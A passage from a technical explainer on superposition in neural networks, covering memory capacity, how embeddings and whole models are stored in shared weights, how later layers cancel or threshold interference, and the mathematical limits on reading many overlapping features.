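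Choosing one of n values takes log₂ n bits, so at the threshold the matrix stores about 0.72 bits per weight, compared with two for a threshold neuron at its limit. The matrix stores less because the correct value must score higher than every competing value.

Memories of moderate size can hold more than the formula predicts, because the threshold approaches its limiting form very slowly. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction, d² = n(2 log n − 3 log log n), which fits their simulations well. For d = 1,000, it raises the predicted capacity from about 46,000 pairs to about 67,000.

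A memory can also hold more pairs if a later layer can work with a shortlist of values. Barnfield and colleagues consider a weaker test, in which the right value only has to beat the average of its strongest competitors. If those competitors are the top 1%, a right value that passes is also in the top 1%. The capacity is proportional to d², without the logarithm, and for d = 1,000 their formula gives about 123,000 pairs, nearly all of which pass.

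The matrix's weights don't all have to be independent. Giorlandino and colleagues also consider two linear layers with a narrow layer between them. In their simplified problem, the pair keeps 92% of the capacity when the middle layer has half as many dimensions as the input, and 62% when it has a quarter as many.

### Learned embeddings

All these capacities apply to keys and values that are random and fixed. A network that learns its embeddings can arrange them to suit the facts it has to store.

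Ravfogel and colleagues trained single-layer transformers on made-up facts about 4,096 subjects. The facts used up to 16 relations, comparable to "birthplace" or "employer" in real data, and each relation matched every subject to a different randomly chosen answer. With 16 relations, the network had 65,536 facts to learn. It learned all of them with 128 dimensions when it could adjust its embeddings, but needed 512 when the subjects' embeddings stayed at their random starting values.

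The gap widens as the number of subjects grows. In a further experiment with eight relations, the researchers varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. With trainable embeddings, the number of dimensions needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects, or to its square root if the feed-forward block could widen too.

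They explain the difference with a construction in which each subject's embedding contains its answers. For R relations and N subjects, the embedding has R blocks of about log N dimensions each, and each block holds the code for one answer. Codes in different blocks are orthogonal because their nonzero entries are in different dimensions. A small network selects the block for the relation in the question. In trained networks, a separate linear readout for each relation could recover the answer from the subject's embedding almost perfectly, as the construction predicts.

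The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers froze the trained network, drew a new set of random facts and calculated subject embeddings that would encode them. The network answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly without further training. Its feed-forward block had therefore learned to select an answer from an embedding rather than to store the facts.

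These savings are in dimensions, not total storage. Every subject needs its own embedding, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of parameters is about the same as when the facts are in the weights. The facts are now in a lookup table, which takes little compute to use because the network reads only the rows it needs.

When the embeddings were too small, the answers interfered with one another. With 16 relations and between 24 and 48 dimensions, about four in five errors were the correct answer for a different relation of the same subject, as if the network had given someone's employer when asked for their birthplace. Random guessing would produce this kind of error less than 1% of the time.

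### Whole models in one set of weights

The same arithmetic can store entire networks. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) gave each task its own model and stored all the models in the same weights. They wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task loses its ability to do earlier ones.

In the simplest version, each task k has a key cₖ, a random list of +1s and −1s with one entry per input. For a single neuron, the stored weights are

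w = c₁⊙w₁ + c₂⊙w₂ + … + c_K⊙w_K

where wₖ is the weight vector for task k and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. To use the model for task k, the network multiplies the input x by cₖ before applying the weights. Each sign in cₖ multiplied by itself gives 1, so the neuron computes wₖ·x plus interference from the other models. Their signs are still scrambled, so their contributions average zero over random keys.

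Without the keys, models for similar tasks would interfere badly, because their weights are likely to be similar. The keys separate even identical weights. Suppose two tasks both need the weights (1, 1, 1, 1), and their keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The stored weights are (2, 0, 2, 0). For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), each model should give 4, and the stored weights give 4 with either key. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first model should give 1, but the stored weights give 2. The method works best when many inputs each contribute a little to the response, so that the other models' contributions, with their scrambled signs, can cancel.

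Cheung and colleagues calculate that each unwanted model contributes about 1/√M of the product of the lengths of the weight and input vectors, where M is the number of inputs. With 50 models and 784 inputs, the 49 unwanted models together contribute about √(49/784), or a quarter, of that product. The right model's response must be well above this level. They argue that natural images make this possible because they vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. They also show that training one model through its key has almost the same effect on the shared weights as training it separately and then adding it in, so the models can learn while superposed.

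The main test used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels in a different fixed order, and the network trained on 50 tasks in succession, for 1,000 steps each. Afterward, its average accuracy on the last ten tasks was 97.6%, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary network. Two earlier methods, which discourage changes to the weights that matter most for previous tasks, had scored 97.0% and 97.2%. An average over the ten most recent tasks is weak evidence about the older ones. But in a network with 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer, accuracy on the first task was virtually unchanged after 49 more tasks, though it fell more in smaller networks.

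The keys take little space to store. The version with random signs needs one extra number per input for each layer and task. Another version uses powers of a single key made of complex numbers; it needs only one extra number per task and reached 97.2%. Random rotations separated the models slightly better in a small network, but a rotation takes about as much space to store as a separate model.

The method also worked on a larger image classifier, ResNet-18. Cheung and colleagues trained it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and then on four further sets of ten classes. It lost surprisingly little accuracy on the original classes, while an ordinary network lost a great deal, even with a separate output layer for each task. In all these tests, the researchers had to specify which key the network used, or at least when it changed keys. In one experiment on rotating images, using 1,000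 keys instead of ten gave worse results. They did not determine how many models can share one set of weights.

Later systems have applied the keys to activity instead of weights. *MIMONets* (2023) multiplies each input by a different key, adds the results and passes the sum through a single network, which processes all the inputs at once. *MIMONets* then separates the outputs. With N inputs, this makes the network almost N times faster, but the separation no longer follows from simple algebra because the network contains nonlinear functions.

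*Superposed Latent Autoencoder* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses random keys to compress images. An ordinary autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a code and back, saves space by shortening each code. This method keeps the codes long and adds several together in one block of memory. Applying a code's key to the sum returns that code plus interference from the others, as in Kohonen's memory. A second network learns to remove much of that interference before the image is rebuilt. With the same storage per image, this reduced the reconstruction error by up to 56%.

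## How a later layer ignores or cancels the irrelevant patterns

Most networks have no separate component for removing interference. The next layer has to do it with its ordinary weights, biases and nonlinear functions.

### The null space of a readout

In the running example, neurons 1 and 2 have activity (1, 1) for pattern a and (1, −1) for pattern b. A neuron in the next layer with weights (½, ½) outputs ½ + ½ = 1 for a and ½ − ½ = 0 for b. Neuron 1 contributes ½ in both cases, but for b, neuron 2 contributes −½, which cancels it.

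The *null space* of a weight matrix is the set of activity vectors that the matrix maps to zero. For the readout (½, ½), it consists of all multiples of (1, −1), so the strength of b doesn't affect the output. An input of 3a + 1,000b produces the activity (1,003, −997), and the readout still gives 3.

Multiplying the weights of the two layers gives the same result. If W₁ contains the weights of neurons 1 and 2, and W₂ is the readout, then

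W₂W₁ = ½(1, 0, 1, 0) + ½(0, 1, 0, 1) = (½, ½, ½, ½)

which is pattern a itself. Together, the two linear layers take the dot product of the input with a, so everything orthogonal to a disappears. Some of it disappears at the first layer, where pattern c and a fourth pattern, d = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, both give (0, 0). Pattern b gets through the first layer and disappears at the second, because W₁ writes it into the null space of W₂.

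A later layer can ignore many patterns in a wide layer. If it takes r readouts from m neurons, and no readout is a weighted sum of the others, the null space they share has m − r dimensions. A single readout from 1,000 neurons therefore ignores 999 dimensions of activity. But one readout may ignore a pattern that another extracts. The readout (½, −½) extracts b and ignores a, and the only activity that both readouts ignore is (0, 0). The network can use b for one purpose and ignore it for another without changing the activity.

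The cancellation depends on exact proportions. If the weights were (0.51, 0.49) instead of (½, ½), the readout for a would include 0.02 of b's strength. With b at strength 5, that adds only 0.1, but with b at strength 1,000, it adds 20 to a reading that should be 3. A nonlinear function between the two layers can also prevent the cancellation. If neurons 1 and 2 had ReLUs and rested at zero, the activity for b would be (1, 0), and the readout for a would give ½ instead of 0.

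#### Preparing a movement without making it

Neuroscientists have looked for this kind of filtering in the brain. When a monkey prepares to reach, neurons in its motor cortex change their activity well before the arm moves, even though the motor cortex connects to the spinal cord. The standard explanation was that preparatory activity is a weaker version of the activity during movement, too weak to drive the muscles.

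In *Cortical activity in the null space* (2014), Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues proposed that preparatory activity doesn't move the muscles because of its direction. They showed monkeys a target but made them hold still until a signal to reach. Using recordings from the reach, they fitted weights that predicted muscle activity from a weighted sum of neural activity. When they applied the same weights to recordings from the waiting period, the predicted muscle activity was close to zero. The neurons had changed their activity, but most of the changes cancelled out in the sum. The same analysis suggested that this kind of cancellation also weakens the preparatory signals that travel from the premotor cortex to the primary motor cortex.

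These weights came from a statistical fit, and nobody had traced the connections. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, objects that the cortex and the muscles could be correlated because they share an input, in which case the fitted weights would not describe a real readout. He also points to earlier experiments, with a very similar task and a similar weighted sum, in which activity during the delay already pointed in the direction of the coming movement. At least part of that activity therefore lay outside the null space. The monkeys in the earlier experiments could move their eyes freely, whereas Kaufman's had to keep looking at the centre of the screen. Gaze direction affects neurons in these areas, so it could have distorted either result.

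Experimenters know the readout of a brain-computer interface exactly, because they choose its weights. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) had three monkeys move a cursor using the activity of about 90 recorded units (single neurons or small groups) in the motor cortex. They worked with the ten dimensions in which this activity varied most. Two of these dimensions set the cursor's velocity, and the other eight had no effect on it.

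The distribution of activity in the eight ignored dimensions depended on the monkey's neural activity in the other two, and the researchers could use this link to predict it accurately. By contrast, predictions that assumed the brain chooses whichever pattern needs the fewest spikes were off by 73%, where 100% means no match at all. The readout discards any activity in the eight dimensions, but Hennig and colleagues conclude that the brain may have limited freedom to use them for separate computations.

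*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021) describes a simulated circuit in which this filtering can fail. Early in preparation, the model's activity strayed outside the null space of the muscles and the simulated hand drifted, although the activity eventually settled in the null space. Penalising premature movement during optimisation solved the problem in networks that used feedback to correct their activity as it developed. A simple strategy without feedback could not contain the activity that caused movement.

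### Cancellation by opposing weights

Opposing weights can also make a neuron ignore two inputs when they occur together, but respond when either occurs with something else. Two researchers built a small network that uses this to recognise the names of famous athletes. The input has one entry for each first name and one for each last name. The network has to accept Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning but reject Peyton Ruth.

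Each first name has a score, and the matching last name has the opposite score. For example, Babe has +1 and Ruth −1, while Peyton has +2 and Manning −2. One neuron uses these scores as its weights, so it computes ReLU(s), where s is the sum of the two names' scores. A second neuron uses the negated scores, so it computes ReLU(−s).

For Babe Ruth, s = 1 − 1 = 0, and for Peyton Manning, s = 2 − 2 = 0, so both neurons are silent. For Peyton Ruth, s = 2 − 1 = 1, so the first neuron fires, and for Babe Manning, s = 1 − 2 = −1, so the second fires. An output neuron can subtract both activities from ½ and accept the name if the result is positive.

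In principle, these two neurons can handle any number of athletes, provided that no two share a first or last name. But with 1,000 athletes and scores between −1 and 1, neighbouring scores are only about 0.002 apart, so an error of that size in one weight could make a wrong pair cancel or prevent a right pair from cancelling. When the researchers trained a two-neuron network and then randomly changed each of its parameters by about 10%, its accuracy dropped, although further training restored it. The network also loses the athlete's identity, because every famous name produces the same activity, (0, 0). A later layer therefore can't use these neurons to look up which sport the athlete played.

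#### Inhibition

If a ReLU follows the sum, the cancelling signal doesn't have to match the irrelevant signal exactly. It only has to be large enough to bring the total to zero or below, because the ReLU turns any negative total into zero.

Elhage and colleagues found a mechanism of this kind in small networks that they trained to compute the absolute values of many sparse features, each between −1 and 1. Without sharing, this takes two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The networks had fewer neurons than features, so some neurons had to serve more than one feature. In one network that the researchers examined closely, some of the shared neurons had very unequal weights. For example, a neuron with the weights 2 and −½ computes

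h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

and then adds ½h to the output for x₁ and 2h to the output for x₂. The table shows what happens when one feature is active.

| Input | h | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | ½ | ¼ (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

With the equal-sized weights 1 and −1, and output weights of 1, each feature would add an unwanted 1 to the other's output. The unequal weights increase one of these errors to 4 and reduce the other to ¼. This helps because a second neuron can remove the large error. The second neuron fires when x₁ is positive and has a strong negative weight to output 2. If it subtracts 5 when x₁ = 1, the total for output 2 is 4 − 5 = −1, which the output's ReLU turns into zero. Subtracting 4 or 6 would also give zero.

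The network contained two such pairs of neurons, along with a few weights that this explanation doesn't cover. The inhibition can cause an error when both features are active. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the shared neuron adds 5 to output 2, the second neuron subtracts 5, and the network misses x₂ completely.

### Thresholds

If the interference is already negative, a ReLU can remove it without any help from a second neuron. The code that stored three colours in two neurons, with their directions 120 degrees apart, works this way. When one feature is active at strength t, the three readouts give

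(t, −t/2, −t/2)

and a ReLU turns this into exactly (t, 0, 0). As Shi and colleagues note, this works at every strength. Doubling t doubles the interference but doesn't change its sign, and the ReLU only needs the sign. No linear readouts could do the same, because they would have to produce three independent outputs from two numbers.

This method requires feature strengths that are never negative. A strength of −1 would give (−1, ½, ½), so the ReLU would delete the one real feature and keep two false ones. The method also works only when one feature is active at a time.

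In a layer of m neurons, at most m + 1 directions can all overlap negatively with one another. If some pairs may be orthogonal, the limit rises to 2m, which a layer can reach by using both directions along each of m orthogonal axes. A layer of 1,000 neurons could therefore hold up to 2,000 features without positive overlaps. With more features than that, some pairs of directions must overlap positively, and a ReLU on its own lets positive interference through.

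#### Removing positive interference with a bias

A negative bias lowers every reading before the ReLU acts, so small positive interference also falls below zero. A network trained by Elhage and colleagues learned this method. It stored five rare features in two dimensions, with their directions forming a regular pentagon, and its biases were slightly negative.

When five feature directions form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero but keeps both readouts of 0.31. Adding a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU makes those two zero as well, but it also lowers the correct readout from 1 to 0.69.

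Larger weights can compensate for the lost strength, but only at one feature strength. Multiplying the result by 1.45 brings 0.69 back to 1, but a feature at strength ½ comes out as 0.28, and one weaker than 0.31 disappears. At strength 2, the active feature's reading is too high, at about 2.4, and both neighbours show false readings of about 0.45. The method therefore suits features that are either absent or present at a fairly constant strength.

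A bias works better when the overlaps are smaller. In the memory with 100 random pairs in 1,000 dimensions, the right value scored about 1, while the highest score among the 99 wrong values was usually about 0.12. A bias of −0.2 would reduce all the wrong scores to zero and leave the right one at about 0.8, so the network would not need a separate step to compare the scores.

#### Requiring several neurons to agree

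Thresholds can also solve the athlete problem. In another hand-built network by the same researchers, six neurons recognise eight athletes. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 for each first and last name of four of the athletes. It outputs 1 if both names in the input belong to its four athletes, even if they come from different athletes, and 0 otherwise. For example, the first neuron's four athletes include Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning, so it also fires for Peyton Ruth.

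Each athlete is on the lists of exactly three neurons. The output neuron adds up the six activities, subtracts 2.5 and accepts the name if the result is positive, so three neurons have to fire.

| Name | Neurons that fire | Sum minus 2.5 | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babe Ruth | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | accept |
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 0.5 | accept |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | −0.5 | reject |
| Babe Jordan | none | −2.5 | reject |

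The lists follow a binary code that gives each athlete three digits, such as 111 for Babe Ruth and 101 for Peyton Manning. Neurons 1 to 3 respond to athletes with a 1 in the corresponding position, and neurons 4 to 6 respond to those with a 0. Two athletes whose codes differ in one digit share two neurons, so a mixture of their names never activates more than two.

Sixty-four athletes would need six digits, so only twelve neurons. A famous name would activate six neurons, and the closest wrong name would activate five. The difference is still one neuron but a smaller part of the total, so the larger network would tolerate less error in each neuron. Unlike the two-neuron design, this one preserves the athlete's identity, because each famous name activates a different set of neurons.

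A six-neuron network trained on this task used both designs. A couple of its neurons fired for famous names, and others formed pairs with opposite scores.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas, such as "(x₃ and x₆) or (x₂ and x₄)", and found threshold codes in them. For each "and", the trained network had a code, a set of neurons that received positive weights from both inputs. Each neuron in the code computed roughly ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − b), with b learned in training.

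Codes that share a neuron can produce false signals. Suppose "x₃ and x₆" uses neurons 4 and 10, and "x₂ and x₄" uses neurons 4 and 7. If only x₃ and x₂ are true, neuron 4 fires even though neither "and" is satisfied. Neurons 7 and 10 don't fire, so a later layer can ignore the signal by responding only when both neurons of a code fire.

These structures appeared in the trained weights much more often than they would by chance. As the formulas grew, the networks ran out of ways to arrange codes with little overlap, and their accuracy broke down. Adler and colleagues saw no sign that the networks had another method to use when this one failed.

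### Attention and gates

A ReLU compares each reading with a fixed threshold, whereas the attention layers of a transformer compare readings with one another. At each position in the text, an attention layer computes a query vector q. Each position that it can draw on has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and receives a score sᵢ, which is the dot product of q and kᵢ multiplied by a constant. The layer then outputs

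Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

This way of turning scores into weights is the softmax function. It makes every weight positive, and the weights add up to 1.

Kohonen's memory multiplies each value by the overlap itself, whereas the exponential greatly widens the differences between good and poor matches. Suppose there are 100 entries, and one key has an overlap of 1 with the query while the other 99 are orthogonal to it. If each score is ten times the overlap, the matching entry's weight before normalization is exp(10), or about 22,000, and each of the others has a weight of exp(0), or 1. After normalization, the matching entry receives 99.6% of the total weight, so its value is retrieved almost unchanged.

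This depends on large differences between the scores. If the scores were the overlaps themselves, without the factor of ten, the matching entry would receive only 2.7% of the weight. Training can increase the differences by making the query and key vectors longer.

Softmax never reduces a weight to exactly zero, so a very large number of poor matches can together outweigh a good one. With a million orthogonal entries in place of the 99, the matching entry would receive 2.2% of the weight, even with the factor of ten. The weights also add up to 1 when nothing matches, so the layer then returns an average of irrelevant values. A network can avoid this by including an entry whose value is zero and whose key gets a moderate score, so that it takes most of the weight unless another entry matches better.

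Softmax weights are an example of gating, in which one signal multiplies another. A gate close to zero blocks a signal regardless of its direction, without an exact balance or a suitable threshold. Many current transformers also have gates in their feed-forward blocks, where the output of one set of weights multiplies the output of another. But gating a shared neuron affects every pattern that uses it.

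A gate may let the brain prepare some eye movements without making them. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) studied the part of a monkey's frontal eye fields that helps the eyes follow a moving object. Preparatory firing there predicted the movement that followed, which is evidence against the null-space explanation for this region, although the population's activity did partly reorganise between preparation and movement. The researchers propose that the region's output controls how strongly visual motion drives the eyes. A monkey looking at a stationary point could then raise this signal in advance without moving its eyes, because there would be no visual motion for it to multiply.

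## When interference can no longer be removed

A later layer can cancel or suppress interference only while the interference is small or has the right sign. As a layer represents more features, their directions have to overlap more, and as more features are active at once, the overlaps add up. Eventually, different combinations of features produce the same activity, and no later computation can tell them apart.

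### The minimum overlap

Suppose a layer has m neurons and N features, and each feature direction wᵢ has length 1. If N is greater than m, the directions can't all be orthogonal. To find the smallest possible total overlap, add up the outer product of each direction with itself:

S = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + w_N w_Nᵀ

The diagonal entries of each outer product add up to 1, because they are the squared entries of a vector of length 1. The m diagonal entries of S therefore add up to N. Their squares add up to at least N²/m, which they reach when all m entries are equal. The squares of all the entries in S therefore also add up to at least N²/m.

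That last sum also equals the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over every i and j, including i = j. The N cases where i = j contribute 1 each, and subtracting them gives

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ N²/m − N = N(N − m)/m, summed over all i ≠ j

The sum counts each pair twice. For five directions in a plane, the minimum is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The regular pentagon reaches this minimum because each direction overlaps two others by 0.31 and two by −0.81, so its squared overlaps add up to 1.5.

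Dividing the minimum by the N(N − 1) terms gives the average squared overlap, and the largest can't be smaller than the average. This is the Welch bound on the worst pair:

max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((N − m)/(m(N − 1)))

For five directions in a plane, the bound is 0.61, but the pentagon's worst overlap is 0.81 because its overlaps are unequal. Three directions 120 degrees apart meet their bound of ½ exactly. For large N the bound approaches 1/√m, which is also the typical overlap of random directions. With 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.030 and random directions typically overlap by 0.032. A careful arrangement can therefore remove the few unusually large overlaps but barely reduce the typical one.

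Choosing different readouts doesn't remove this limit either. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that the same minimum applies to any linear readouts that give 1 for their own feature. Weaker readouts can reduce the interference below this minimum, but they shrink the signal too. In the pentagon, multiplying every readout by 0.4 reduces the total squared interference from 7.5 to 1.2, but a feature at strength 1 is then read as 0.4. If the features vary independently around zero with variance 1, a formula from Shi and colleagues shows that this scaling still reduces the total squared error from 7.5 to 3, the lowest that any linear readouts can achieve.

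Training doesn't necessarily spread directions as evenly as random selection does. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum average squared interference. They also examined 40 sets of directions from trained models, most of them from sparse autoencoders, which researchers fit to a network's activity to find candidate feature directions. Even with the best linear readouts, all 40 exceeded the minimum, by 0.6% to 20%. Sparse autoencoders fitted to an untrained copy of one model stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so most of the excess probably comes from what the models had learned.

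### How interference adds up

If k features are active at strength 1, the readout for an inactive feature is the sum of k overlaps. With random directions, this sum is typically about √(k/m). The table shows the effect in a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, if any reading above ½ counts as "present".

| Active features | Typical interference | Inactive features wrongly read as present, per input |
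| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 62 |

Doubling the number of active features from 10 to 20 raises the typical interference by only 40%, but it makes false readings about 700 times more common. The threshold is then three and a half standard deviations above zero instead of five, and the tail of a bell curve falls steeply in that range.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for yes/no features that are active at random. If the directions are spread evenly enough, adding a suitable bias to the readouts and applying a ReLU almost always identifies which features are active, as long as there are at most on the order of m/log N of them.

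Features in real data don't occur at random, which can make interference less harmful. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December". If the directions of these features overlap positively, each raises the other's reading, which helps when both are present. The overlap causes an error only when one occurs without the other.

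### When two combinations look the same

The three colour directions at 120 degrees add up to zero:

(1, 0) + (−½, √3/2) + (−½, −√3/2) = (0, 0)

If red, green and blue are all active at the same strength, the two neurons are therefore as inactive as when no colour is present. No reader can tell these two cases apart, just as none could distinguish the dark red from the salmon that mapped to the same point. Increasing the strength of all three colours equally makes the error larger but doesn't change the neurons' activity.

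If features can take any strength, positive or negative, then in a layer of m neurons with more than m features, some different combinations of features produce the same activity. Any m + 1 directions in m dimensions are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, is zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side gives two such combinations, each with about m/2 features. No method of reading the activity can therefore recover every combination of more than m/2 features.

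Collisions are rare when features are sparse, because a collision needs several features at once. If each colour is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, all three appear together in one of every 8,000 inputs. Collisions are much more common if the features tend to appear together, and someone who chooses an input with all three colours at equal strength will cause one every time.

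### Linear readers and sparse readers

Some mixtures are recoverable in principle but not with the usual readouts. For example, if red has strength 1 and green has strength ½, the readouts along the three directions are ¾ for red, 0 for green and −¾ for blue. A ReLU sets the blue readout to 0, but the red readout is still too low and green is still missing.

A different reader can recover both colours if strengths are never negative and at most two colours are present. Equal amounts of all three colours cancel, so the activity determines the strengths only up to a constant added to all three. At least one colour is absent, so the lowest strength must be zero, which fixes the constant. Subtracting the lowest reading from each reading and dividing by 1.5 gives the correct strengths of 1 for red, ½ for green and 0 for blue.

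This is a small case of *sparse optimisation*. Of all the lists of allowed strengths that would produce the observed activity, the reader picks the one with the smallest total. If negative strengths are allowed, the total is the sum of the absolute values. The method comes from compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that studies how to recover sparse vectors from fewer measurements than they have entries.

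#### The cost of using one linear map

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how wide a layer must be for a single linear map to recover every sparse combination of features. They assume that at most k of the N features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, and require every readout to be within ε of the true strength. A width on the order of k² log N is enough for any fixed ε.

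The proof keeps every overlap below ε/k, so that k of them can't add up to more than ε. Random directions achieve this with a width of 4k² log N/ε², by the same counting argument used to find how many almost orthogonal directions fit in a layer. For a million features and ε = ½, the layer needs about 22,000 neurons when 10 features are active and 88,000 when 20 are. The number of features matters much less, since going from a million to a trillion only doubles the width.

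Garg and colleagues also prove that no linear map can do much better. The width must be at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(N/k) if ε is a fixed number below ½, N is large, and k grows no faster than log N. Their proof has to allow for readouts that differ from the feature directions. The feature directions can even be nearly parallel, as long as each readout is nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions.

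The proof puts the response of every readout to every feature in an N × N table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed m. With a rank this low, the off-diagonal entries can't all be small. The same is true for any large enough subset of the features, so every such subset contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then implies that there are enough of these pairs for some readout to respond this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating those k features together shifts the readout by more than ε.

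Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout doesn't avoid the limit. Garg and colleagues show that, for yes/no features, a layer still needs a width of about k², ignoring logarithmic factors, to identify the active features in every combination.

#### Every combination or almost every combination

Sparse optimisation needs a width on the order of only k log(N/k) to recover every combination exactly. This assumes that the activity contains no noise and that the feature directions in any small group behave almost like orthogonal ones, which suitably scaled random directions do with high probability. But decoding each input requires solving an optimisation problem, which a single layer of weighted sums and ReLUs can't generally do.

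Linear readouts also need less width if they can fail on rare combinations of features. The k² comes from the worst case, in which k features all push the same readout in the same direction. For a random set of features, the overlaps partly cancel, and their sum grows with √k instead of k. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* finds that a width proportional to k is then enough, apart from factors that don't depend on k.

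| Reader | What it must achieve | Approximate width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One linear map | Every strength within ε, for every combination | k² log N |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | The right set of yes/no features, for every combination | k² log N |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | The right set of yes/no features, for almost every random combination | k log N |
| Sparse optimisation | Exact strengths, for every combination | k log(N/k) |

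Trained networks probably fall between the two extremes. Features that belong to the same topic are often active together, so the active set isn't random, but the inputs aren't chosen to produce the worst combinations either.

### Free combination leaves less room

The number of active features matters so much because combinations use up the layer's possible states. In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note published by the AI company Anthropic, Olah (2023) explains this using neurons that are either on or off. He distinguishes superposition from *composition*, in which a network represents an object by combining independent features, such as a colour and a shape.

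Suppose a network has to represent 16 kinds of object, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. If it has one neuron for each kind, it needs 16 neurons and can represent any set of these objects at once, such as a red circle and a blue square. If it has one neuron for each colour and each shape, it needs only eight, but a red circle with a blue square activates the same neurons as a red square with a blue circle. Four neurons are enough if each kind of object gets its own on/off pattern, since four neurons have 16 such patterns. But this code can represent only one object at a time, and a later neuron can't generally pick out a colour or a shape with a weighted sum.

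A group of m on/off neurons has 2ᵐ states. If n features can occur in any combination, each of the 2ⁿ combinations needs its own state, so n can't exceed m. If the features never occur together, the same neurons can represent 2ᵐ of them, although reading them takes a nonlinear function. Olah concludes that composition and superposition compete for the same states.

Sparse features allow fewer combinations but can be stored in fewer neurons. If 10,000 features combine freely, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If exactly ten are active at a time, there are only slightly more than 2¹¹¹, so 112 on/off neurons have enough states for all of them. Any method of reading the features needs at least this many neurons, and simple methods need far more. For N features with k active at a time, this minimum grows roughly as k log(N/k), as does the number of neurons that sparse optimisation needs.

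### Errors that grow from layer to layer

A small error in one layer becomes part of the next layer's input. If each layer doubles the error it receives, an error of 0.01 exceeds ½ after six layers, which is enough to flip a yes/no feature. Deep networks that compute with overlapping features therefore need a way to remove errors before they grow too large.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues study this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), using a network that computes the "and" of every pair of features. Each neuron has a weight of 1 from each feature in a random subset and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. A readout checks whether two particular features are both active by averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

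Suppose 20 neurons have features 1 and 2 in their subsets, and two of those neurons also have feature 3. If only features 1 and 2 are active, each neuron outputs 1, and the average is correctly 1. If feature 3 is also active, the two neurons that have it output 2, and the average rises to 1.1. If features 1 and 3 are active without feature 2, the same two neurons output 1, and the average is 0.1 instead of 0.

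One such error is harmless, but in a chain of these layers the errors could grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each computing layer. It works by rounding. Two ReLU neurons can round a reading z that should be 0 or 1:

f(z) = 2·ReLU(z − ¼) − 2·ReLU(z − ¾)

This gives exactly 0 for any reading below ¼ and exactly 1 for any reading above ¾, so 0.1 becomes 0 and 1.1 becomes 1.

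The layer has too few neurons to round each feature separately. According to Shi and colleagues, the construction combines rounding with a random code whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. This code suits rounding because yes/no features then add up to whole numbers, so a small departure from a whole number must be an error.

Rounding needs a clear gap between the values for "present" and "absent". Hänni and colleagues show that if a weighted sum separates the two cases by only a tiny margin, a further layer may be unable to compute the "and" of two such features in a usable form. They therefore require every readout to be close to 0 or 1, not just on the correct side of a threshold.

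With correction layers, a network of width m can carry out a long series of logical steps on up to about m^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of active features must stay small at every step, and the network may fail on a negligible share of inputs. The published argument is only a sketch. Hänni and colleagues also cite experiments on GPT-2 in which small changes to the model's activity barely affected its output. They consider this weak evidence that trained networks correct errors.

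Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prevent errors from accumulating in a different way. Their network computes a chosen list of "and"s, and at the end of each stage a threshold at ½ recovers every answer exactly. The network then encodes the answers in shared neurons again, so the next stage starts without error. The construction treats inputs differently according to how many answers they affect. An input that affects few answers goes to overlapping groups of neurons assigned to those answers. The basic version assumes that only a small fixed number of features are active, and the resources it needs grow steeply as that number increases.

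### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

If few features are active at once, a layer can store M yes/no features with a number of neurons proportional to log M. Adler and Shavit show that computing M new features can take far more neurons, at least on the order of √(M log M).

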